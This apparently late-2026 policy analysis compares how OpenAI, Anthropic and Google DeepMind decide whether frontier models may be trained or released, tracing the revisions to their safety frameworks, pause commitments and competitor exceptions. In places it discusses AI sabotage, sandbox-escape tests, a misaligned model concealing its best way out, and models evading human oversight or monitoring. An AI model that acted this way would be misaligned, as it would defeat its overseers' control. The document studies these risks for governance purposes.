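OpenAI said in September that it was already applying the guidelines. Within about two weeks, it dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the handling of their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that the three had violated its policies on sensitive information, and that it hadn't dismissed them for raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

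An outsider can't tell from the two statements who is right. But a written dissent is useful only if its author feels free to be blunt, so the fear the researchers describe would weaken the process even if it were mistaken.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It described their first assessments as "complementing our safety cases". thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was pleased with the choice of assessors but pointed out that they wouldn't have the employee-level access Altman had promised in September.

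Apollo's assignment gives a good idea of what a safety case about sabotage might have to establish. It will assess four claims:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions.
- Demanding tests and red teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
- The models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- If a model did reason about it, OpenAI would be able to detect that reasoning.

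The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, which may be difficult to support now that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor.

Apollo plans to have six people work inside OpenAI for four months and to publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

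In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It also extended its reviews beyond training, so a model must pass one safety review before OpenAI's employees can use it for practical work and another before customers can use it. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, but doesn't commit to having it do so.

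OpenAI relies on different protections at each stage. It says it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so during research it depends heavily on sandboxes and other security measures. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out or contact agents they should be isolated from. This test could miss the best way out, because a misaligned model might not reveal it. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI also accepts that it shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone.

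Once a model is in wider use and less tightly contained, OpenAI depends more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. Good behaviour in the sandbox can't establish how the model will behave outside it, so OpenAI needs new evidence about the model's aims at that point.

Outsiders can't easily tell from OpenAI's announcement how convincing its safety cases are. Under the September guidelines, internal overseers and auditors see the cases, while the public disclosures concern serious incidents. Outsiders might therefore learn more about the cases that failed than about those that justified a training run. Apollo's reports could provide some evidence about the latter.

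### Proof of safeguards at shared thresholds

OpenAI has also proposed that other developers follow similar rules. On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, suggested limits that no developer would cross "until our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior achieves a certain concrete milestone". *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that he thinks AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that capabilities might then improve faster than monitoring.

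Pachocki wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, or fragment of text. If a model gives the correct tokens in a passage the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to three tokens, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. The model is then about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

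A developer can measure perplexity without devising a test for each dangerous skill. But Pachocki concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and that they miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time, but outsiders can't verify the figures because they come from its internal code. Low perplexity also doesn't show what a model would do with its abilities, so OpenAI wants to use other evaluations alongside it.

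Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea in a post on 30 November. They proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities. Developers could raise these limits as safety techniques and human abilities improve, but would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what a model does.

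Altman and Brockman argue that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it were far beyond human understanding. If so, a developer would have to show both that its model has good aims and that people could still understand and correct it. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the two wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and called on other leading developers to make the same commitment.

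They also cited the competitive disadvantage of the September pause as a reason for common standards, which would keep a cautious company from falling behind its rivals. InfoCom notes that they didn't say how anyone would enforce the limits or what part governments might play. It is therefore unclear who would decide whether a developer had proved its safeguards sufficient. Under the September guidelines, OpenAI's own executives make that decision.

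## How Anthropic's promise changed from version to version

In 2023, Anthropic made a promise similar to OpenAI's proposal that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. It gave up that promise in most circumstances in 2026. Between September 2023 and July 2026, Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, changing what it has to argue, who judges the argument and what happens if the argument fails.

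### From a promise to pause to a recommendation

In version 1.0, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to follow the corresponding safety procedures. It used "scaling" to mean making models more capable through either more computing power or better algorithms. It also promised not to deploy a model at ASL-3 until thorough red-teaming found "no risk of catastrophe".

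Anthropic wrote in the same document that the higher levels might require affirmative evidence of a model's safety, which was "generally not possible today". So it was promising to pause unless researchers solved an unsolved problem. It expected even the ASL-3 requirements to become difficult, binding constraints, perhaps within a year or two.

Anthropic also said it would not relax its safeguards if other companies' language models made dangerous information easier to get, because doing so could start a "race to the bottom". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes one narrow exception. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", where a bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it.

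In version 2.0, Anthropic made "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes this as maintaining the earlier commitment, but the conditions for triggering it became less definite. Under version 1.0, for example, a model would count as ASL-3 if it succeeded at half of a list of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Under version 2.0, Anthropic would instead make an affirmative case that the model was far enough below each threshold.

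Anthropic explained that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that the best tests changed too often for its Board to approve them in advance. It also dropped a fixed sixfold margin for further growth in a model's training and extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. These changes are reasonable for a young science, but they left outsiders with fewer definite results to check.

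In version 2.1, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Because it thought dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups, it promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It added new thresholds in the same version. But when it applied ASL-3 about two months later, the old promise would have required it to have tests for ASL-4.

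The table sets out the main phrases. The quotations in the row for versions 2.0 to 2.2 come from version 2.2.

| Version | What must be argued | Who decides | If the argument fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Red-teaming finds "no risk of catastrophe" before an ASL-3 model goes into use | The Board approves tests in advance | "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" |
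| 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | "an affirmative case" that the model is well below a threshold, or that it has the required safeguards | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | "restrict model deployment and further scaling" |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | "a strong argument", as a recommendation to the industry | The same two people, plus the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if marginal risk plays "a major role" | A delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
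| 3.1 to 3.4 (April to July 2026) | The same, with some thresholds redefined | The same, though the Trust can also request outside review | The same, though Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases |

Version 3.0 replaces Anthropic's commitment to withhold a dangerous model until its safeguards are adequate with a commitment to publish its assessment of the risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The same two executives make the final decision. Version 2.2 required them to tell the Board and the Trust before going ahead with a deployment, but they now tell both bodies promptly after approving a Risk Report.

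Anthropic has also changed what it means by a catastrophe. In 2023, it meant thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In version 3.0, its examples are existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems". An attack that killed 5,000 people would clearly have counted in 2023 but might not now, so an argument that catastrophic risk is low may cover fewer harms than it used to.

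### Anthropic's plans and its advice to the industry

Anthropic built version 3.0 around a table with four rows, one for each kind of danger. Each row separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The summary below also includes Anthropic's expectations for its own performance.

| Danger | Advice to the industry: make a strong argument that … | Anthropic's own plan | What Anthropic expects |
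|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 safeguards | To meet the standard, but it "cannot make guarantees" |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | even well-funded teams of experts won't | Apply safeguards of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers | Nothing stated |
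| Sabotage by AI systems | the systems won't make a later global catastrophe substantially more likely | Describe its models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring in Risk Reports | To meet the standard, but it "cannot make guarantees" |
| Automated research | users, thieves, insiders and the models themselves won't cause a catastrophe | Carry out security research, logging, alignment tests and searches for jailbreaks, and publish the results with outside review | To lead the industry, but it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" |

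Anthropic's plans come closest to its advice in the row on known weapons, though they seem to go further on theft. The advice mentions only precautions against opportunistic thieves, while ASL-3 security should also stop organised criminals. Anthropic can therefore reasonably expect to meet this standard, and the only reason it doesn't guarantee this is that attackers keep adapting.

Anthropic's plan for novel weapons falls short of what it advises, since it designed ASL-3 to guard against attackers weaker than well-funded experts. It also plans to identify the most worrying routes to such weapons and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to them. That might limit the harm from an attack, but it wouldn't show that a model hadn't contributed to one. Given these plans, it makes sense that Anthropic doesn't forecast meeting the standard.

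Anthropic's plan for sabotage is to report on the risk, so it could carry out the plan in full even if its findings were alarming. The standard it recommends is fairly easy to meet at first, because a developer can rely mainly on its models' lack of ability while sabotage is merely plausible. As the risk gets harder to rule out, the developer will probably need some combination of monitoring, restrictions on its models and evidence that they don't tend to deceive people. Anthropic's own sabotage reports have already had to move in this direction.

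For the row on automated research, Anthropic could complete every project on its list and still be unable to make the argument it recommends. For instance, its planned logs could help it discover that an engineer had misused a model, but they wouldn't be enough to show that no insider could use the model to cause a catastrophe.

### Promises that depend on competitors

In Appendix A of version 3.0, Anthropic makes three promises that depend on what its competitors do:

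- If it has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and a clear lead over its competitors, it will delay as needed to make a strong argument for safety, for as long as it believes it has that lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument for safety, it will delay its own highly capable models until it at least matches those competitors' efforts to reduce risk.
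- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The promises to delay apply only to highly capable models, defined as those that have passed the threshold for automated research, so they leave out some dangerous models. For example, if Anthropic had a two-year lead and a model that could help experts design a new pathogen but couldn't speed up research much, it would not have promised to delay that model, even if it had no argument that the model was safe.

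The promise to match careful competitors may also seldom apply, because it requires strong evidence about all of them. Suppose three competitors have highly capable models, and for each there is an 80% chance that it can make a strong argument and that Anthropic can tell. If these chances are independent, the promise applies with probability

0.8³ ≈ 0.51

or about half the time. One reckless or secretive competitor would be enough to release Anthropic from it. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it won't have enough information to determine whether one of these situations applies, and will have to use its judgement.

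### A dangerous model and a rival two months behind

Suppose Anthropic has a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic can't make a strong argument that the model is safe, and a rival will have a similar model in two months.

Under version 2.2, this model would have passed the higher of Anthropic's two thresholds for AI research. Anthropic would have needed at least ASL-4 security and, it expected, an affirmative case about the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals. Without these, it would have had to stop deploying the model and pause the training of any model at least as capable. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could have approved interim measures only if these gave the same level of assurance. If no such measures existed, Anthropic would have had to replace the model with a weaker one and, if it couldn't secure the weights, delete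 them. Anthropic wrote these steps for ASL-3 and thought the harshest would rarely be necessary, but a more dangerous model would presumably require steps at least as strict.

The rival could have changed this outcome. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic broadened its exception for competitors in the second version of the policy. The change allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent safeguards. Two months probably counts as imminent. If Anthropic did so, it would have had to put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate the risk.

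Under version 3.0, a rival this close probably means that Anthropic has no clear evidence of a lead, so its promise for when it has such evidence doesn't apply. Anthropic would then have to delay only if it had strong evidence that the rival, and any other competitor about to have such a model, could make a strong argument for safety. The table assumes that there is only one rival.

| What Anthropic knows about the rival | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
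|---|---|---|
| The rival has strong safeguards and can argue for them | Anthropic has to stop | Anthropic has to delay until it matches the rival |
| The rival has weak safeguards | Anthropic may weaken its own, but has to press for regulation | Anthropic may continue, but has to report the risk |
| Very little | Anthropic probably has to stop | Anthropic may continue |

The two versions therefore differ less than one might expect when Anthropic knows how careful its rival is. They differ most when it doesn't know, which seems the most likely case because companies keep much of their security and testing secret. Williams and Freund similarly point out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and lower them if competitors didn't have them, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

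#### What Anthropic would have to report

If Anthropic continued, version 3.0 would still require it to publish some of its reasoning. Once it determined that the model posed significant extra risks, it would have 30 days to publish how this changed its last Risk Report, even if only its employees were using the model. In the next report, it would have to assess the risk, discuss whether it was meeting its own recommendations and explain whether the benefits justified going ahead.

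Anthropic might argue that its model added little to an existing danger. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe would be 3% with only a rival's model in the world and 3.5% with both. Anthropic could then say that its marginal risk, the risk its model adds, was half a percentage point. But the rival could do the same calculation starting from Anthropic's model. Each company might conclude that it was adding very little, while the world faced a risk of 3.5%.

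Version 3.0 adds requirements for cases where Anthropic judges that the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk, and justifies continuing partly by its own small marginal contribution to that risk. Anthropic then has to compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that justification plays a major role in the decision, the Board and the Trust have to approve the Risk Report explicitly.

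This is a real check, but it could come too late if a rival is two months behind. Risk Reports appear every three to six months, so the rival could catch up before the next one. If Anthropic started using the model internally between reports, it would have to explain that decision afterwards. Version 3.0 requires the Board and the Trust to approve the report but doesn't clearly require their approval before internal use begins. Internal use may be the most consequential use of a model that speeds up AI research.

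Outside review could also come after the Board's decision. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the Board receiving it and have 30 days to comment publicly. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the review before the Board decides.

### How the thresholds moved after February

Anthropic revised its definition of automated research twice within five months of version 3.0. Readers had pointed out that "two years of progress in one" could mean doubling either the pace of progress or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, Anthropic made clear that it meant the pace. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, progress is ninefold. Two years of progress in one would then be

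9 × 9 = 81

or an 81-fold improvement. Anthropic also added another way to reach the threshold, which is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

In version 3.1, Anthropic compared the pace of progress with what it would expect if AI weren't contributing much to the research. In version 3.4, it added that the pace must also be double the fastest pace sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Suppose that earlier pace was ninefold a year, and that progress would now have slowed to threefold without AI's help, but AI keeps it at ninefold. This would count as a doubling under version 3.1 but not under version 3.4. One year at ninefold equals two years at threefold (3 × 3 = 9), but doubling the earlier pace would require 81-fold a year (9 × 9 = 81).

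Anthropic explained that the threshold should mark the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", when AI rapidly speeds up its own development. If AI only offsets a slowdown, it said, the pace may well stay constant. The aim is sensible, but the narrower definition also makes the promises to delay and the requirement for outside review less likely to apply. Anthropic still declared the threshold met in November.

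In version 3.3, Anthropic also rewrote the threshold for novel weapons. In February, a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" attackers such as expert teams with moderate resources. Since May, the capability requirement has been stricter, and a model must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, of whom there might be only hundreds in the world. But Anthropic lowered the harm the weapon would have to cause, from far worse than COVID-19 to comparable with it or worse.

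This matters for Anthropic's judgement in June that Mythos 5 hadn't crossed the threshold. Anthropic warned that the model could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers, which sounds much closer to the February wording than to the wording it adopted in May. Mythos 5 might still have fallen short of the old threshold, which required a more destructive weapon. But readers who compare Risk Reports over time need to know that the threshold has changed.

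Some later changes strengthened oversight. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic has needed the Trust's approval to choose the reviewers. In version 3.4, however, Anthropic reduced the number of employees who must receive the complete report from all those with regular clearance to at least 200, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some information.

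### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic defends version 3.0 mainly by pointing to a collective action problem, in which companies would be safer if they all acted together but each may lose by acting alone. It argues that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

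When Anthropic announced the change, it also said it had originally hoped that, by the time it needed safeguards that one company couldn't put in place alone, governments would see the dangers and help to coordinate. Instead, governments acted slowly, and policymakers turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. Anthropic decided to acknowledge this, along with its ambiguous test results and its doubts about security, and to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels.

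Changing the promise early had some merit. If Anthropic had waited until a pause was due, it would have been rewriting the promise with a valuable model ready for release, and outsiders would have had less time to object. But Anthropic also gave up the promise before learning whether it would really have lost so much by keeping it.

Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gave a fuller explanation in a blog post. Williams and Freund list perverse incentives as another part of the company's justification. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had passed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. The November declaration on automated research fits this explanation, since it came after Anthropic had made such declarations much less burdensome, but it doesn't prove it, because the models had also become more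 capable.

### Did Anthropic drop its promise to pause?

Critics complained that Anthropic had dropped its central promise, and some argued that the old commitment was stronger than the company now suggested. Karnofsky agrees that the move away from pausing is the biggest change in version 3.0, but calls the old commitments "implied".

That word doesn't fit version 1.0, in which Anthropic wrote "we commit to pause". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, calls this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect of the RSP". In version 3.0, Anthropic also described its previous policy as applying "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This omits the exception for competitors, which would have made the old promise look weaker. So people who thought the promise was firm read it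 much as Anthropic described it.

Others thought Anthropic had started to weaken the promise in 2024. They objected to the interim measures in version 2.0, which seemed to let the company deploy a model indefinitely without meeting the ASL-3 standard. Anthropic hadn't specified what would happen if that standard proved unachievable. Under version 1.0, if a deployed model turned out to be more dangerous than its tests had shown, Anthropic would have stopped offering it to new customers. In a serious case, it would also have written a detailed account of what went wrong and changed its policy.

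Interim measures had to provide the same level of assurance as the standard they replaced. If they did, nobody would have been less safe. But Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer would have judged whether the measures met that requirement while the company was waiting to sell the model.

Williams and Freund, who stress that their views are not GovAI's, disliked version 3.0 at first but became more positive. They agree that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They argue that breaking a promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, while a pause would have been a credible warning and might have helped to solve the collective action problem that Anthropic cites. They don't expect an admission of high risk in a Risk Report to have the same effect.

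They worry less about this than some critics because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and because the exception had already made the promise conditional. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last option because relying on the exception would have tempted Anthropic to understate its marginal risk. Version 3.0 doesn't entirely remove that temptation, since Anthropic may still use marginal risk to justify continuing, but it does require the Board and the Trust to approve the decision when that argument matters most.

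Anthropic could also have kept more of the promise. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have required the Board to approve any deployment above a certain level of ability, or committed to minimum staffing for its safety goals. These promises would have been much less burdensome than an open-ended pause, and competitors' behaviour is little reason not to make them. They also think that, by Anthropic's own logic, the company should push harder for regulation, though they recognise that the political climate makes this difficult.

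They value the Risk Reports, especially because these cover models that only employees use, but they note that Anthropic still sets most of its own goals and judges its own progress. They also find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to keep even the commitments that don't depend on competitors. Version 3.1 partly addresses this by adding that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that Appendix A doesn't cover. Anthropic described this as a clarification, since it had always been free to pause. But critics were asking when it would be obliged to pause, and the new sentence doesn't oblige it to.

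### Amodei's call for more time

In September 2026, about seven months after the rewrite, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for others.

The essay amounts to a request for more time, which follows from Anthropic's defence of version 3.0. If competitors slow down together, none of them has to fall behind, so the company's main reason for not promising to pause becomes much weaker. Researchers would also have longer to work out how to make the arguments that Anthropic recommends, though they might still not succeed. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that affirmative evidence of safety was generally not possible, and three years later it still offers no guarantee for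 its most advanced systems.

In the second part of the essay, Amodei announced a pause in releases and a training delay. Appendix A doesn't seem to have required either, so Anthropic appears to have used the freedom it spelled out in version 3.1. This is some evidence that it will slow down without a binding promise. But version 3.4, still the latest version of the policy in November, allowed Anthropic to end a voluntary pause whenever it chose.

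## What other developers promise if the argument cannot be made

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI still has a written rule to stop developing a model that is too dangerous, and the rule applies whether or not OpenAI is ahead of its competitors. OpenAI first published such a rule in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's, and changed it in April 2025. In May 2026, it added a second framework, for regulators. The table compares the three documents.

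| | December 2023 | April 2025 | May 2026, for regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI has to show | Safeguards bring the risk down to "medium" for release, or "high" for further development | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | The remaining risk is within "acceptable" levels |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate, though the board can overrule them | The same | The same, with oversight by OpenAI Ireland's board in the EU |
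| What stops otherwise | Release or further development, depending on the risk | Release at the High level, and development too at Critical | Release |
| What can go on regardless | Work that makes the model safer | Work under weaker safeguards, if a rival has gone ahead without comparable ones | No exception for rivals |

### OpenAI's rule for Critical models

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI planned to rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the model's ability to act by itself. It would rate each model once without safeguards and once with them, and use the second rating to decide whether it could release the model or make it more capable. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi liked that the framework set separate limits for release and further training.

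This rule was definite, but in the April 2025 version OpenAI called its method of measuring safeguards "flawed". To get the second rating, OpenAI would run the same ability tests on the model with its safeguards in place. A model that had learnt to refuse questions about pathogens might then score low just because it refused the test questions, which isn't good evidence that it would hold out against a persistent attacker. The April 2025 version replaced the second rating with a Safeguards Report, in which staff list the ways the model could cause severe harm, assess how well the safeguards work against each, and estimate the remaining risk.

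This is much closer to a safety case, but OpenAI didn't specify how confident anyone has to be in the report's conclusions. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes this complaint and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", though it considers the new version better organised than the old one.

The evidence can also be thin. For each known route to severe harm, OpenAI has to establish "one or more" of several claims. If the danger is a misaligned model, OpenAI can argue that the model cannot do the harmful task alone, has good values, follows instructions, would be caught, or cannot act outside its sandbox. Read literally, the wording requires only one of these claims. OpenAI no longer seems to think the last one is enough, since it accepted after the attack on Hugging Face that it shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone.

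In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet decided what safeguards a Critical model would need, so in its framework it committed to "halt further development" of any such model until it had specified them. The framework also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risks during development. OpenAI therefore has to write the standard and then meet it, and it decides for itself when it has done both and can resume development.

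#### How the halt worked for Astra

In one example in the 2023 framework, OpenAI expects a model to become Critical in cybersecurity within six months and stops training it until the safeguards are ready. OpenAI had far less warning about GPT-6 Astra. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, says the company decided only the night before that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, after evaluations over the previous few days.

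OpenAI stopped some work, which is better evidence that it will act on its rule than anything in the rule itself. Infosecurity Magazine reports that on 18 August OpenAI was still holding back Astra workloads until it had moved them to more secure systems. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, said that staff couldn't proceed for "as long as it takes to get there", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

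In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. But when it confirmed Astra's rating on 1 September, it still cited the April 2025 version and explained in a blog post what safeguards a Critical model required. It began releasing Astra two days later. OpenAI was therefore deciding what its standard meant while it had a valuable model almost ready for customers. Anthropic avoided that position by rewriting its policy early.

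#### Who can overrule the chief executive

In both versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. The company's leadership also appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can decide without the group's advice. In 2025, OpenAI made explicit that leadership may accept whatever risk remains.

The board can reverse a decision under either version, but it may now be harder for the board to know when it should. In 2023, OpenAI promised to give the board a monthly report and the relevant documents without being asked. The 2025 version instead gives a board committee "visibility into processes" and lets it request reports. OpenAI also weakened its promise of independent checks. In 2023, it said qualified outsiders would audit its test results, but since 2025 they test a model only if OpenAI thinks this is warranted and they are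 available.

OpenAI's Preparedness team was responsible for the monthly reports. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and moved its senior staff elsewhere. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), OpenAI denied this and said it had research leaders for each danger, all reporting to its head of safety.

#### Dangers that OpenAI added and removed

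OpenAI also changed which abilities count as Critical. In 2023, a model counted as Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest, or if it could copy itself out of OpenAI's systems. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and moved self-replication to a list of abilities that it studies but that don't trigger a halt.

OpenAI argued that many risks from persuasion need society-wide remedies and that these risks don't fit its definition of severe harm, which is death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi accepts that society has to respond too but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI. That seems right for the extreme case, since a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything could presumably talk people into causing severe harm by OpenAI's definition.

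The cybersecurity definition, by contrast, became easier to meet. The 2023 version included a model that could find and exploit serious flaws "across all software projects", while the 2025 version requires only that a model can do so in many well-protected critical systems. Astra might not have met the 2023 definition.

### When a rival goes ahead without safeguards

In 2023, OpenAI made no exception for competitors. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer produces a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It has to "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and the adjustment must meet these conditions:

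- It doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges it.
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this claim.

These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's old exception, which also covered rivals that were only about to pass a threshold. The last condition may not require much, though, because if the rival has no safeguards, almost any would be more protective.

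OpenAI would also often struggle to confirm what a rival has done. InfoCom reports that when OpenAI proposed common standards in November 2026, it complained that it had to make costly safety decisions without knowing whether other companies applied comparable standards. The exception is therefore easiest to use when a rival publishes its model's weights, because outsiders can then test the model.

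A less conspicuous part of the framework may matter more. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are good enough, it also considers the risk from other companies' models that have passed the same threshold and are already in use. Suppose a novice trying to make a known pathogen has a 0.1% chance of success with the tools of 2021, 0.4% with a rival's model and 0.5% with OpenAI's. OpenAI compares its model with the tools of 2021 when it decides whether the model is High, so it would count a fivefold increase. But when it decides how strong its safeguards must be, it can consider that the rival's model has already raised the chance to 0.4%.

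That is a reasonable thing to know, but it lets competitors' carelessness influence an ordinary decision. OpenAI doesn't have to announce this or show that its safeguards are better than the rival's, both of which the formal exception would require.

### A second framework for regulators

OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) announced the document in May and wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

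The new framework is stronger in some ways. It requires OpenAI to document why a model's risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. It also covers smaller disasters, including single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI could also be breaking California's law if it ignored the framework.

But OpenAI promises less about development in the framework it wrote to satisfy the law. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI won't deploy the model until it has taken further measures. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved for continued development", but OpenAI doesn't explicitly promise to stop developing a model whose risk is unacceptable. The framework covers use inside the company only in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The halt at the Critical level is in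 OpenAI's separate, voluntary framework.

Persuasion returned in this document as "harmful manipulation", one of its four categories of risk. OpenAI has set levels for the other three categories but not for this one, and it calls its approach here exploratory. It thinks monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing beforehand.

### The unfinished rewrite

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards throughout training. OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which, according to Constantin, dated from 2023.

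In September, OpenAI wrote that it was working on a framework to "codify these practices", meaning its guidelines on safety cases for training. In a November post, it added the review before internal use. It appears not to have published the new version by the start of December.

Until OpenAI combines these rules in one document, it is hard to tell which of the old ones still apply. For instance, under the April 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews every deployment the framework covers. In November, OpenAI did not clearly repeat this promise, which could be loose wording or a real change. It is also unclear whether OpenAI intends to keep the exception for careless rivals.

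### OpenAI with a rival two months behind

In the earlier example, a model compresses two years of AI progress into one, its developer has no strong argument that it is safe, and a rival is two months behind. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic would probably have had to stop, unless it could use its exception for rivals. OpenAI might not have to stop, because its Critical threshold for AI research is higher.

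OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it cuts the time between generations of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustains this for several months. OpenAI's example of the second test is a generation that takes four weeks, so the same progress would have taken 20 weeks in 2024.

This model would therefore probably be classed as High. OpenAI would have to protect the weights and report on its safeguards against misalignment, and it couldn't release the model until it had sufficiently minimised the risks. But it could keep making the model more capable without a strong argument that this was safe.

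If the model were also a superhuman research scientist, it would be Critical and OpenAI would have to halt. The rival wouldn't change this at first, because OpenAI can use its exception only after a rival has developed or released such a model. Two months later, OpenAI might be able to continue under weaker safeguards if it confirmed that the rival's safeguards were worse and publicly admitted what it was doing.

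### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind bases its Frontier Safety Framework on Critical Capability Levels, which it sets for misuse, machine learning research and misalignment. In version 3.0, it identifies ways a model could cause severe harm and defines each level as the minimum ability a model would need to do so. METR counts the framework among those with conditions for halting both deployment and development.

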